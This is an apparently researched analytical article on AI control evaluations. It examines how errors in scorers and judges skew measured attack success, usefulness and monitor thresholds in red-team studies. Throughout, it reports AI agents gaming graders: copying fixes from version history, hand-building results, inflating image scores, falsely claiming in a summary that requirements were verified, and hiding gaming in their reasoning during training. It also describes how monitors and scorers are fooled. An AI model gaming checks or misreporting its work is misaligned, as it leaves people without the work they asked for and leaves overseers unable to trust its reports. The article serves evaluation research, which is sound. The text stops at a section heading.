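The effect on the attack success rate would depend on how much of the main task the success rule requires. Qwen3.5-397B completed the side task in about 89% of its attack runs, but it passed every main-task test in only 134 of 3,108 honest and attack runs combined. Requiring a perfect main-task score would cap its attack success rate at about 5%. With so few successes, a handful of runs that passed only because the firewall was off would noticeably change the rate.

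### How often judges of attacks are wrong

Few control evaluations report how often their side-task scorers agree with people, but research on AI security has tested similar judges. *Defense-as-Skill* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that load add-on instructions, some of which contain a hidden attack. A model judge read the record of each run and decided whether the attack had worked. The researchers then inspected equal numbers of runs that the judge had marked as successes and failures.

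When Yang and colleagues inspected the judges' verdicts, they confirmed 96% of the recorded successes in the final evaluation and 88% of those from a separate judge used to build the dataset. They confirmed every recorded failure they inspected, so all the disagreements were cases where a judge had credited an attack without the required effect. They caution that the perfect result for failures doesn't mean the judges never miss an attack. The inspection also used the same targets and success criteria as the judges, so it would not have revealed harm that those criteria left out.

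These runs had many steps and real tool use, so they resemble control evaluations fairly closely. But the 96% figure would not carry over to settings where attacks rarely work. Suppose a judge has an α of 4% and misses nothing. If 500 of 1,000 attacks succeed, the judge adds 20 false successes, and 96% of the successes it records are real. If only 50 succeed, it adds 38 false ones, and the share of real successes falls to 57%. Side-task success rates can be low in practice, as on SHADE-Arena, where the smallest Qwen model that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested had a recorded rate of 5.6%.

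Judges can also err in the other direction. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automated judges on 596 human-labelled responses to harmful requests. One was a classifier trained for judging, and the others were small general-purpose models prompted to act as judges. The table gives error rates and attack success rates derived from Gao's results.

| Judge | α | β | Attack success rate |
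|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of human labels | – | – | 45% |
| Specialised classifier | 16% | 3% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 13% | 35% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 83% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1% | 94% | 3% |

The measured attack success rate on identical responses ranges from 3% to 53% depending on the judge. The classifier overestimates the rate, and the general models underestimate it. Phi-3.5-mini, one of the general models, has a false positive rate (α) nearly as high as the classifier's, but it still underestimates attack success because it misses far more real successes than it falsely reports.

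We can infer little about a current control evaluation from the sizes of these errors. Gao used small open models, a single dataset and untuned instructions, and cut each response to its first 512 tokens (roughly a page of text). The judges also had to recognise harmful text, whereas a side-task scorer usually has to establish what an agent did to a system. Many side-task scorers avoid open-ended judgement. Of the 14 that Hollinsworth and colleagues used on SHADE-Arena, 7 were ordinary programs, 5 relied on a language model and 2 combined both. Most of those that used a model asked it one narrow question. Evaluators still can't assume which way a judge errs without checking its judgements against those of people.

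In long runs, the verdict can also depend on how much of the run the judge sees. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge that saw only a customer-support agent's goal and final answer had a false-alarm rate of 33%, despite instructions not to treat a claim as faulty just because it couldn't verify it. In a scorer, such false alarms would be false negatives. Hollinsworth and colleagues had their judge relabel a sample of SHADE-Arena steps. It kept about 95% of its labels when it saw the same information, but 83% when it could read the full transcript up to each step. The sample had an unusually high share of difficult steps, and most of the changes were to steps the judge had first left undecided.

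An average error rate can also hide large differences between side tasks. *Simulated Control Evals* (2026) compared success rates from simulated runs with those from LinuxArena and found that 5 of 92 side tasks accounted for about half of the total squared error. Some of that error comes from the simulation, and the paper could not determine exactly how much comes from the judge. Similarly, in the BashArena labels, almost all the false alarms in honest runs came from the firewall side task. An evaluator who checks a scorer on a random sample of runs could easily see too few from the side tasks where it fails.

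## What changes when the main task is passed by a hack?

Evaluators use the main-task scorer to measure usefulness in honest runs. In attack runs, they use it to check whether the work provides cover for the side task, so a pass matters only as evidence that a reviewer would accept the work.

One main-task verdict can usually measure both whether the work is useful and whether it looks normal, since finished work tends to be both. A hack, meaning a single act of grader gaming, can look normal without being useful. When an agent gets the tests to pass without fixing the bug, the person who asked for the fix gains nothing, but a reviewer who looks only at the test results sees nothing wrong. The same hack can therefore count as a failure in an honest run, where usefulness matters, and as a success in an attack run, where the work only has to look normal.

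### Cover in attack runs

Suppose a red team carries out 1,000 attack runs. In 200 of them, the agent completes the side task and the monitor does not flag the run. The table shows the main-task outcomes for those 200 runs.

| What happened to the main task | Runs | Main-task verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did it properly | 80 | Pass |
| The agent passed it by a hack | 60 | Pass |
| The agent failed it | 60 | Fail |

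If the success rule requires passing the main task, the scorer counts 140 successful attacks, or 14%. If the evaluators discount the hacks, 80 remain, or 8%. If the rule ignores the main task, the rate is 20% whether or not they discount the hacks.

The harm did happen in these 60 runs, unlike in runs where a side-task scorer records a false success, but it is unclear whether anyone would have discovered it. The evaluators can't determine this by reading the runs more carefully, because it depends on how people check the agent's work outside the test.

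The argument for 14% assumes a company that accepts an agent's work whenever the tests pass. If the evaluation's scorer runs the same tests, the company would also accept a hack that passes the scorer. The hack therefore gives the agent real cover, so leaving those 60 runs out of the count would hide a weakness in the safeguards.

The argument for 8% assumes that someone inspects the work. An engineer who found the bug still there would wonder what the agent had been doing and might discover the side task while investigating. An attack that depends on a hack would then fail in practice, so 14% would overstate the danger. If reviewers would notice half of the hacks, 30 of the 60 hacked runs would go unnoticed and the rate would be 11%.

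The lower figure also assumes that the review comes in time to prevent harm and that missing work arouses suspicion. If the side task was to leak passwords, the engineer can't undo the leak, however soon they find the unfixed bug. Where honest agents often fail their tasks, reviewers will see so much unfinished work that one more case may not prompt a search for sabotage. Even the 60 runs with a failed main task might then escape closer attention, which is an argument for reporting the 20% as well.

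### What a reviewer would see

Some hacks are much harder for a reviewer to notice than others. Luo and colleagues describe a SWE-bench Pro task in which GPT-5.6 searched the project's version history, found the change that had originally solved the problem and submitted nearly the same code. A reviewer would therefore have seen a good solution.

A copied solution like that gives the agent excellent cover in the test, but in ordinary use it would rarely have one to copy, because companies ask for fixes that don't exist yet. The agent would have to do the work itself or fail, so the test run doesn't show whether it would have had cover. Evaluators would need to know how the agent performs with the history removed to count such a run with the 80 or with the failures.

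Agents can also type in a result that they were supposed to calculate. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, traced where the values in agents' answers came from. In a task about annotating clinical gene variants, GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks for a value that it was required to compute but that was already in the instructions. In another run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 could not run the software that the task called for, and it admitted to building the results by hand to resemble the software's output. In such cases, the finished file gives a reviewer little evidence that the calculation is missing, but a reviewer can discover this by asking to see the calculation.

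Other hacks are visible in the submitted work. In the audit by Luo and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to make a version field default to "1.0" when a user left it out. It added the default, saw that this broke some existing tests, and removed it. It reported in its summary that the field now defaulted to an empty string, and also that it had verified all the requirements. Anyone who compared the summary with the request would have seen that the requested default was missing.

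While working on a program to reproduce an image, GPT-5.5 added a rule that altered stretches of a single row of pixels. The rule raised the similarity score from 0.988 to 0.994, just above the pass mark of 0.99. The judges counted the pass as unearned but did not find enough evidence to call it a violation. A reviewer reading the code would at least have asked what the rule was for.

METR's staff, checking runs by hand, also found gaming easy to recognise when the model described its strategy, but in other cases they needed to know the task and read the code closely. A reviewer could therefore miss nearly all of the 60 hacks in the example or catch nearly all of them, depending on which kinds they are and how much time the reviewer has.

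### How closely do people check AI-written work?

The best evidence that reviewers notice what tests miss comes from METR (2026), in which four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automated tests. That figure is adjusted for their strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had adopted.

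Some of the rejected changes did not fix the problem, which supports the 8% reading. Others had poor style or broke other code. A maintainer who asks for tidier code has no particular reason to suspect sabotage, so the rejection rate is higher than the rate at which an attacker would draw suspicion. The changes also came from agents released in 2024 and 2025, and METR did not select them for gaming. They show that a change can pass tests without satisfying a maintainer, but not how often a maintainer would recognise a hack.

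Reviewers also report being wary of tests on AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and asked what most often convinces them that they have checked a change enough to approve it. For changes written by people, 41.0% chose tests that cover the risky behaviour and 28.5% chose their own reasoning through the critical cases. For AI-written changes, 23.8% chose tests and 55.2% chose their own reasoning. When asked how they check complicated logic, only 15.0% included trusting AI output if the tests pass.

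Surveys record what people say they do, though. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions labelled as written by a person or by AI. The label had no clear effect on their decisions, and they accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was more complex.

In real projects, many AI-written code changes have no recorded human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 such changes in popular code repositories and found no recorded review of any kind for 61%. Most of the reviewed changes had comments only from other AI agents, and about 16% of all the changes had a recorded review by a person. The share that a person reviewed is probably higher, because maintainers can look at a change without leaving a comment.

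Review habits also seem to be changing quickly. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analysed public activity on GitHub. Among the AI-written changes that projects accepted, the share with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the same as for human-written changes. But in 40.1% of cases, the only person who examined an AI-written change was the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5% for human-written changes. AI-written work appears to get more independent review than human work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

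Because review practices vary this much, an evaluator can't choose between 14% and 8% from a general figure and has to state which kind of review the main-task scorer represents. 14% is the better estimate for a company that merges code automatically once the tests pass. The rate should be closer to 8% if engineers check every change against the original request before the harm takes effect.

The evaluator should also state whether that review is already part of the protocol. If the protocol includes an engineer who inspects finished work, the evaluator should have someone play the engineer in the test and count their objections alongside the monitor's flags. The main-task verdict would then represent only later scrutiny, such as that of the software's users. If it also represented the engineer's inspection, the evaluation would credit the protocol twice for one review.

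### Usefulness in honest runs

Now suppose the same agent carries out 1,000 honest runs under the protocol. The scorer passes 600 of them, and 150 of those passes are hacks. Recorded usefulness is 60%, but the agent did the intended work in only 450 runs, or 45%.

The argument about reviewers doesn't apply to usefulness. A reviewer who trusts the tests may accept all 600 submissions, but the 150 that passed by a hack still don't do the task. An evaluator can therefore count hacks as successes in attack runs and as failures in honest runs without being inconsistent. For the company that merges whatever passes its tests, the right figures would be an attack success rate of 14% and a usefulness of 45%. This is worse than the result from counting every pass as real (14% and 60%) or from discounting every hack (8% and 45%).

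However, 45% may be too low as a forecast of what the company would get from the agent. Jain's rerun of SWE-bench Pro suggested that an agent can often do the work when the shortcut is gone, though this varies by task. Luo and colleagues removed the solution from the version history in one programming task, and fresh runs still passed legitimately. In another task, three models had each passed by downloading a published description of a robot that they were meant to reconstruct. After the researchers cut off internet access, each model made three new attempts, and only one of the nine passed. If the agent in the example could have done 50 of its 150 hacked tasks legitimately, its usefulness without the loopholes would be 50%.

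Hacks can also make a good safeguard appear to reduce usefulness. Suppose a second protocol differs only in cutting off internet access, and the agent now passes 520 of 1,000 honest runs, 20 of them by hacks. The agent does the intended work in 500 runs, up from 450, because it now completes some tasks that it used to hack. But measured usefulness falls from 60% to 52%, so the company would wrongly conclude that the restriction reduces usefulness by 8 percentage points.

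### Effects on the monitor

Hacks leave traces in the record the monitor reads, so they can change what it flags even when the evaluators have counted the hacks correctly. In principle, this could make a protocol look weaker or stronger than it is. No control evaluation appears to have measured either effect, so both are inferred from how monitors and thresholds work.

Evaluators usually set the monitor's threshold to allow a fixed rate of false alarms. At the 5% rate that METR (2025) used to compare monitors, the monitor in the example could flag 50 of the 1,000 honest runs. Suppose that 45 of the 150 hacks in those runs look more suspicious than almost all the other runs. These hacks use up 45 of the 50 flags, so the evaluators have to set the threshold high enough that only 5 of the other 955 runs, or about 0.5%, exceed it. The monitor then misses attacks that a lower threshold would have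 caught, and the attack success rate rises.

Some evidence suggests that hacks look suspicious. In *Terminal Wrench*, a dataset of hacked command-line tasks published in 2026, a model judge gave hacked runs an average suspicion score of 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.18 for legitimate runs. But that judge was looking for hacks, and a monitor told to look for sabotage might give hacked runs lower scores.

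*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) comes closest to measuring how the allowance gets used up, although it is not a control evaluation. A small model had to match orders with delivery records. It could raise its score dishonestly by dropping orders from the list or marking them complete without evidence. Other models monitored 60 of its runs, which included 14 attempted hacks and 35 honest failures.

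With one set of instructions, a small monitor caught 13 of the 14 hacks but also flagged 20 of the 35 honest failures. With another set, it flagged no honest failures but caught only 4 hacks. A more capable monitor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, caught 9 hacks and flagged one honest failure. These rates are imprecise because there were only 14 hacks, but they suggest that a weak monitor can use up its permitted flags on ordinary mistakes as well as hacks, and that a better one can tell the two apart. In a control evaluation, the monitor would also have to distinguish hacks from side tasks, which Kezendirane did not test.

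Some hacks may not use any of the allowance. Kezendirane scripted 30 runs in which the agent padded the list with extra orders, a trick the instructions did not mention. Gemini usually described the action accurately but flagged none of the runs.

The purpose of the allowance determines whether a flag on a hacked honest run counts as a false alarm. If the allowance limits the time that people spend on harmless runs, flagged hacks should count towards it, because someone has to read them. If the evaluators instead left hacked runs out when setting the threshold, the monitor would flag 5% of the other 850 runs, about 43, plus at least the 45 suspicious hacks. With 88 or more flags per 1,000 runs, the company would need more reviewers than it had planned for.

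The evaluation's accuracy also depends on whether the loophole exists outside the test. If agents game tasks just as often in ordinary use, the company would need the higher threshold there too, and the protocol is as weak as the evaluation suggests. If the loophole exists only in the test, as with a published solution, the protocol would do better in use than in the evaluation.

In attack runs, the distortion goes the other way. Suppose that, besides the 200 unflagged runs, there are 40 in which the agent completed the side task and the monitor raised a flag only because the main-task hack looked suspicious. The evaluation counts these 40 attacks as caught, although the monitor did not detect the side task. If the agent had done those main tasks properly, all 40 attacks would have succeeded, and the attack success rate would be 4 points higher, at 18% if hacks count as cover or 12% if they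 don't.

A flag raised because of the main-task hack rather than the side task can still be useful if someone follows it up. A reviewer who finds the hack may go on to discover the side task, or may decide that the hack explains the flag and stop there. Counting every flagged attack as prevented means assuming that the reviewer always discovers the side task.

The two distortions may not cancel out, because agents may game the main task more or less often in attack runs than in honest ones. Evaluators could measure the effect on the threshold by setting it twice, with and without the hacked honest runs, and comparing how many attacks the monitor catches. To measure the effect in attack runs, they would have to find out why the monitor raised each flag, and its explanations may be unreliable. Kezendirane's small monitor flagged all 25 runs in a second set of padded runs and none of 25 similar-looking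 honest runs, but its explanations described actions the agent had never taken.

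## What happens when attacks are chosen by a scorer that can be fooled?

A red team can search for attacks by comparing sets of instructions or by training a model on the scorer's output. Both methods favour anything that raises the recorded success rate, including unearned passes. A flaw in the scorer that affects few runs under most attack policies can therefore affect many runs under the policy that scores highest.

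### Two policies and a flawed scorer

In an invented example, a red team is choosing between two attack policies. Policy T really succeeds in 12% of its attack runs and never fools the side-task scorer. Policy F really succeeds in only 3%, but it fools the scorer in 15% of its failed runs.

| | Policy T | Policy F |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 12% | 3% |
| Unearned passes | 0% | 14.6% |
| Recorded attack success rate | 12% | 17.6% |

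The red team keeps F and reports 17.6%. The strongest real attack it has found succeeds 12% of the time, so the report overstates the known threat by almost half.

Suppose someone then repairs the scorer. F's recorded rate falls to 3%, which is correct for F. But if the red team has discarded T, 3% also becomes the estimate of the threat, which is a quarter of the correct 12%. The same thing happens if the evaluators instead subtract F's unearned passes by hand. To recover the 12% estimate, they would have to score T again or repeat the whole search with the repaired scorer.

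The original 17.6% is an error on the side of caution only until someone corrects it, so it isn't harmless.

Running each policy more often doesn't help, because extra runs only make the estimates of the recorded rates more precise, and F's recorded rate is higher than T's. With 100 runs each, F ranks above T about 85% of the time, and with 1,000 runs each it almost always does.

The red team picks the wrong policy because F fools the scorer more often than T does. If both fooled it in 15% of their failed runs, T would score 25.2% and F 17.6%. Both scores would be too high, but the red team would still pick T. A search makes equal error rates unlikely, however, because it favors candidates with whatever raises the score, including errors by the scorer. If T never fools the scorer, F scores higher than T once it fools the scorer in more than about 9.3% of its failed runs. If one candidate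 in 50 is like F, a search through 100 candidates has an 87% chance of including at least one.

Missed harm also affects which attack the red team chooses. Suppose a third policy succeeds in 20% of its runs, but in a way that the scorer detects only a quarter of the time. The scorer records a 5% success rate, and the red team discards its strongest attack. To find this mistake, someone would have to read the recorded failures of the losing policies, because the winner's runs would not reveal it.

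### Luck and repeated attempts

Some policies get chosen by luck. If 20 policies that never succeed are each run 50 times and the scorer has an α of 5%, their recorded success rate would be 5% on average. But the best of the 20 would have a 54% chance of recording 12% or more, which would make it look at least as strong as T.

Evaluators can correct for this kind of luck by rerunning the winner and reporting only the new runs, which would average 5%. Rerunning wouldn't expose F, because F would fool the scorer again for the same reason and still score about 17.6%.

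Repeated attempts add to the problem when an evaluation counts a side task as achieved if any attempt at it succeeds. With an α of 5% and no real successes, one attempt has a 5% chance of a recorded success. For ten attempts, the chance that at least one is recorded is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

and for 50 attempts it is 92%. An attack that really worked 5% of the time would produce the same figures under a perfect scorer, so the recorded result can't tell a weak attack from no attack at all.

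This calculation assumes that the scorer's errors are independent. If the scorer always credits only the same 5% of side tasks, ten attempts still give a rate of 5%. Real scorers probably fall between these two cases, since a badly written check fails repeatedly on one side task, while a model judge can give different verdicts from run to run.

Requiring two recorded successes out of ten lowers the 40% to about 9%. This is an easy way to guard against random errors, but F would still meet the requirement more often than T, 55% of the time compared with 34%.

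### An attack that ranked first, then last

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found a reversal of this kind in research on jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model comply with a harmful request. The researchers ran five attack methods on four open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard set. An automated judge flagged responses as harmful, and people labelled 6,642 of these on a scale from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A label of 3 or more counted as harmful.

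Best-of-N, an attack method, makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request and keeps the response that a judge rates most likely to be harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest recorded attack success rate of all the methods. But it fell to last place when the researchers multiplied each method's rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of recorded successes that people confirmed.

The correction may be too harsh. It treats each success as resting on a single flagged response, but a method that makes thousands of attempts may collect several for the same request, which raises the chance that at least one is real. The researchers recommend collecting several for that reason. People also labelled only the responses that the judge had flagged, so the correction can't restore real successes that the judge missed, and some methods may have had more of those than others. Best-of-N's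 first place clearly depended on the judge's mistakes, but it may not have been the weakest attack.

The title refers to the near-chance accuracy of four other judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. The sample was hard because the first judge had already flagged every response in it. The judges would do better across all responses, most of which were refusals or irrelevant. But the hard sample is more relevant to a red team, because a search returns exactly the responses that a judge has flagged.

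Checking the winner with a second judge would be a weak safeguard. On some requests almost all the judges agreed and were wrong, and responses that fooled the other judges usually fooled the remaining one too.

The study gives less support to the idea that attacks learn to fool a judge. One attack method used a judge's verdicts to steer its search, and when a judge called JailJudge scored one model's responses to that method, its AUROC was 0.48, no better than guessing. But neither the judges' scores nor the human ratings rose consistently as the searches went on. Best-of-N can fool a judge without learning, because each of its thousands of attempts is another chance for the judge to make a mistake.

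### Training on a flawed scorer

A red team that trains its attack policy selects attacks repeatedly. In reinforcement learning, each round makes the behaviour in high-scoring runs more likely in the next, so a small advantage can build up.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives an idea of the size of that advantage. One of the team's models retrieved material containing a solution in only 4.32% of its runs on software training tasks. Those runs passed 72.34% of the time, about 12 percentage points above the baseline. If each round of training multiplied the two kinds of run in proportion to how often they passed, retrieval would grow from 4% of runs to about a quarter after ten rounds and about two-thirds after twenty. Real training is less regular, and the model may have retrieved solutions more often on tasks where they were easy to find or on tasks it would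 have passed anyway. Still, a behaviour can become dominant even if it is rare at the start and doesn't succeed every time.

Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe a case at Poolside, a company that builds coding models. Over one weekend, the SWE-bench Pro score of a model in training jumped by 20% to about 64%, which would have topped the leaderboard, above much larger models. The team became suspicious because the model's scores on other benchmarks showed no similar jump. The model had been finding the original fixes in the projects' version history. After Poolside removed that history, its staff found agents looking for the fixes online instead, and concluded that changes to the benchmark could not prevent this while agents had network access.

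A red team might not get such a clear warning. Poolside could compare SWE-bench Pro with other benchmarks of the same ability, but a side task may have only one scorer. Red teams also hope for a sudden rise in attack success, so they have less reason to be suspicious when they see one.

*Steering RL Training* followed the process from the start in Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. The project gave the model medium and hard programming problems and rewarded answers that passed a test function. A deliberate flaw let the model's code replace that function. The prompt named the function but did not mention the flaw. The researchers also ran all the original tests, and counted an answer as gamed if it passed only the model's own version of the function.

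Before training, the model gamed or tried to game 0.09% of problems. In every training run with the flaw, gamed answers outnumbered correct ones within about 80 to 100 of the 200 steps. By the end, the model gamed about 79% of the problems in a separate evaluation. In another 14%, it replaced the test function but also gave a correct answer, so gaming had spread to problems it could solve. Models trained without the flaw gamed almost no problems.

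In some runs, correct answers became rarer towards the end of training. Once the model could replace the test function, a correct answer earned no extra reward. A red team that trained an attack policy this way could start with something like T and end with something like F, and never have both to choose from. It would need to save earlier versions of the policy to recover the stronger attack.

Catching most of the gaming during training does not always stop a model from learning to game. The researchers penalised answers that a detector flagged as gamed. With a simulated detector that was right 90% of the time, the model still learned to game in one of three training runs, and the average gaming rate across the three was 15%. With a detector that read the model's internal activity and was right only about 80% of the time, the model did not learn to game in any run. A detector's overall accuracy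 is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will learn to evade it.

Gaming learned on one task can also carry over to others. Anthropic found that some computer-use tasks in Mythos 5.1's training had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login details, and that related gaming then appeared on tasks held out from training. Anthropic removed the faulty tasks from later training runs, and reports that the model successfully cheats in training at or near the lowest rate of any recent model. So one badly scored side task in a red team's training set could affect the attack policy's behaviour on all the others.

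### Can the red team tell the model not to game the scorer?

A red team wants real attacks and writes the model's instructions, so it could tell the model to pursue the side task properly, without trying to fool the scorer. If the model complied, F's advantage would disappear.

In METR's 2025 test of o3, asking the model not to cheat made no difference. The full results, which Rogero reproduces, show that two other additions to the prompt each lowered the rate of gaming only from 80% to 70%, a difference of two runs in 20. One was a direct request not to reward hack, and the other was a paragraph explaining that researchers would use the work to fight Alzheimer's disease.

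Later models have given mixed results. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents prediction tasks with a planted shortcut. The shortcut raised the score on a public test set but did not help on a hidden one, so the researchers could tell which improvements were real. Half of the prompts included a rule against relying on leaked or duplicated data and similar shortcuts. The rule lowered the average rate of gaming by only 6 points.

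Misunderstanding doesn't explain most of the gaming. For six of the seven agents, a model judge found in at least 88% of the gamed runs signs that the agent had recognised the problem. Asking agents to assess each experiment's validity as they recorded it made little difference. They gamed 56.3% of runs with the request and 55.6% without it.

Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview were more encouraging. *Reward Hacking*, an outside reader's summary of the results, reports how often models gamed coding and computer-use tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. An instruction against gaming roughly halved Mythos Preview's rate on the coding tasks and cut it by more than two-thirds on the computer-use tasks. With the same instruction, the older Opus 4.6's rate fell less on the coding tasks and rose on the computer-use tasks.

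The last column of the table applies these results to the invented example. It shows the rate policy F would record if an instruction changed how often F fools the scorer by the same proportion. Policy T still records 12%, so the red team picks the right policy only where F's rate is below 12%.

| Model and test | Gaming without the instruction | Gaming with it | F's recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|
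| Seven agents, BaitBench | 60.2% | 54.0% | 16.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, BaitBench | 78.9% | 73.3% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.4, BaitBench | 62.2% | 37.8% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, BaitBench | 51.1% | 59.4% | 19.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, impossible coding | 45.0% | 37.5% | 15.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, impossible coding | 37.5% | 20.0% | 10.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, impossible computer use | 24.0% | 31.6% | 22.2% |
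| Claude Mythos Preview, impossible computer use | 13.3% | 3.8% | 7.2% |

To help, an instruction has to cut F's rate of fooling the scorer by a little over a third, from 15% to below 9.3%. GPT-5.4 barely achieves a reduction that large, Mythos Preview achieves it on both kinds of task, and the reductions in the other rows are too small. The BaitBench rates for single agents have margins of 8 to 10 points either way, so GPT-5.4's true reduction could easily be too small as well. None of these tests had a side task, and a model instructed to deceive a monitor may respond differently when asked to be straightforward with a scorer.

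The models in the table all predate the autumn of 2026, and some newer ones game much less even without special instructions. A red team using one of those may find that a single sentence of instruction is enough. It would need to check this on its own tasks, because the results for Opus 4.6 show that the same kind of instruction can help in one setting and fail in another.

Even an obedient model can get passes it did not earn. In the sales report example, an agent that only tidied the totals file would be scored as having caused harm without trying to fool the scorer, so an instruction against gaming would not change its behaviour. The search will still favour a policy that happens to save that file more often than another.

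If a red team searches automatically for the highest-scoring prompt, it may also end up with one that weakens or omits the ban on gaming, because such prompts can score higher. The red team can avoid this by putting the ban in a part of the prompt that the search can't change, but the search may still find other wording that makes the model less likely to follow the ban.

An instruction not to game the scorer is more likely to fail under training than under a search over prompts. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained four models on coding tasks with exploitable tests, using prompts that ranged from requesting gaming to prohibiting it. The prohibitions delayed gaming and made it less frequent, but all four models still learned it. When gaming was prohibited, the models often hid or disguised it in their written reasoning. A red team that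 relied on reading this reasoning could conclude that its instruction had worked when the instruction had mainly changed how the model described its actions.

Good behaviour instilled in a model may not survive later reinforcement learning either. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) began with versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b already trained with the aim of shaping their character. After reinforcement learning on coding tasks with exploitable tests, they too gamed tasks they had not seen before.

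## When do scoring errors make a protocol look safer or less safe than it is?

False positives raise the recorded attack success rate and false negatives lower it. The net effect depends on the scorer's error rates and on how often attacks actually succeed, so the same scorer can make one protocol look less safe than it is and another look safer than it is.

### From the true rate to the recorded rate

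Let p be the share of attack runs that really succeed, and q the share that the scorer records as successes. Real successes make up p of all runs, and the scorer credits 1 − β of them. Real failures make up the other 1 − p, and the scorer credits α of those. Adding the two gives

q = (1 − β)p + α(1 − p)

In the first example of 1,000 attack runs, p was 10%, α was 5% and β was 20%. The scorer therefore recorded 0.80 × 10% + 0.05 × 90%, or 12.5%.

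Subtracting p from both sides gives the scorer's signed bias, which is positive when the recorded rate is too high and negative when it is too low:

q − p = α(1 − p) − βp

The first term is the failures wrongly added and the second is the successes wrongly left out. They cancel at the break-even point, where

p = α/(α + β)

With α at 5% and β at 20%, the break-even point is 5/25, or 20%.

| True attack success rate | Recorded rate | Signed bias (points) |
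|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | +5.0 |
| 1% | 5.8% | +4.8 |
| 10% | 12.5% | +2.5 |
| 20% | 20.0% | 0 |
| 30% | 27.5% | −2.5 |
| 60% | 50.0% | −10.0 |

A protocol that keeps attack success below 20% therefore looks less safe than it is, and one that lets more attacks through looks safer.

Evaluators can often tell whether the recorded rate is too high or too low without knowing α and β precisely, because the break-even point depends only on the ratio between them. If β is four times α, the break-even point is 20%, whether the rates are 5% and 20% or 1% and 4%. Evaluators don't need to know p either, because the recorded rate falls on the same side of the break-even point as the true rate as long as α and β add up to less than 100%. With that 20% break-even point, a recorded rate of 12.5% must be too high, apart from chance variation between runs.

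Break-even points differ greatly between scorers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a model judge with an α of 30% and a β of 10%, which overstates any true rate below 75%. For the judges of harmful responses that Gao compared, the break-even point is about 84% for the specialised classifier and about 1% for the smallest Qwen model. The true rate was 45%, so the classifier recorded too many successes and the Qwen model too few.

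False positives matter most when attacks rarely succeed. Missed attacks lower the recorded success rate by at most a fraction β of the true rate, but false positives can raise it to many times the true rate. In the table, a true rate of 1% becomes almost 6%. Even a protocol that stopped every attack would have a recorded rate of α. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the same problem at Pinterest, where a model labels content to estimate what share of views go to posts that break the rules. If 0.1% of views do, an α of 0.1% makes about half of the recorded violations false.

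The two kinds of error can also largely offset each other. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a model judge that checked whether recommended items were in a catalogue made 24 errors, but these lowered the measured rate by only 4 points. The errors offset each other only near a particular true rate, so if a new protocol changes how often attacks succeed, a scorer that used to look unbiased can give misleading results even if α and β stay the same.

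### Two protocols with the same error rates

If α and β are each the same under two protocols, the recorded difference between the protocols is 1 − α − β times the true difference. With α at 5% and β at 20%, that factor is 0.75.

Suppose attacks succeed in 60% of runs without safeguards and in 10% under a protocol, but the evaluators record 50% and 12.5%. The evaluation correctly shows that the protocol helps, but it shows attack success falling by 37.5 percentage points, to a quarter of its original level, when it actually falls by 50 points, to a sixth.

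Medical researchers have the same problem when they judge whether patients responded to a treatment. If they misclassify treated and untreated patients equally often, the measured effect shrinks towards zero, according to *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes*.

The shrinkage can make a comparison useless. Gao's smallest Qwen judge had an α of 1% and a β of 94%. With those error rates, a true difference of 20 points between two protocols would appear as about 1 point. The order would still be right on average, but telling the protocols apart would take a very large number of runs.

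### How the safer protocol can record the higher rate

When the error rates differ between protocols, even the order can be wrong. The error in a comparison is the difference between the two signed biases:

recorded difference − true difference = bias under B − bias under A

The next example has two protocols. Attacks succeed less often under A, but the scorer also makes more false positives there.

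| | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|
| True attack success rate | 10% | 14% |
| α | 5% | 1% |
| β | 20% | 20% |
| Real successes recorded, as a share of all runs | 8.0% | 11.2% |
| Failures recorded as successes, as a share of all runs | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| Recorded attack success rate | 12.5% | 12.1% |
| Signed bias (points) | +2.5 | −1.9 |

B's true rate is 4 points higher than A's, but the biases shift the comparison by 4.4 points the other way. B's measured rate is therefore 0.4 points lower than A's, which makes B look slightly safer. With β at 20% for both, B looks safer than A whenever B's α is below about 1.5%.

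With 1,000 runs under each protocol and a perfect scorer, A would record the lower rate more than 99% of the time. With this scorer, B records the lower rate about 62% of the time, and adding runs makes this wrong order more likely. In practice, evaluators would probably treat a gap of 0.4 points as a tie and choose based on cost or usefulness. They could still choose B without knowing that it is 4 points less safe.

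### Why error rates can depend on the protocol

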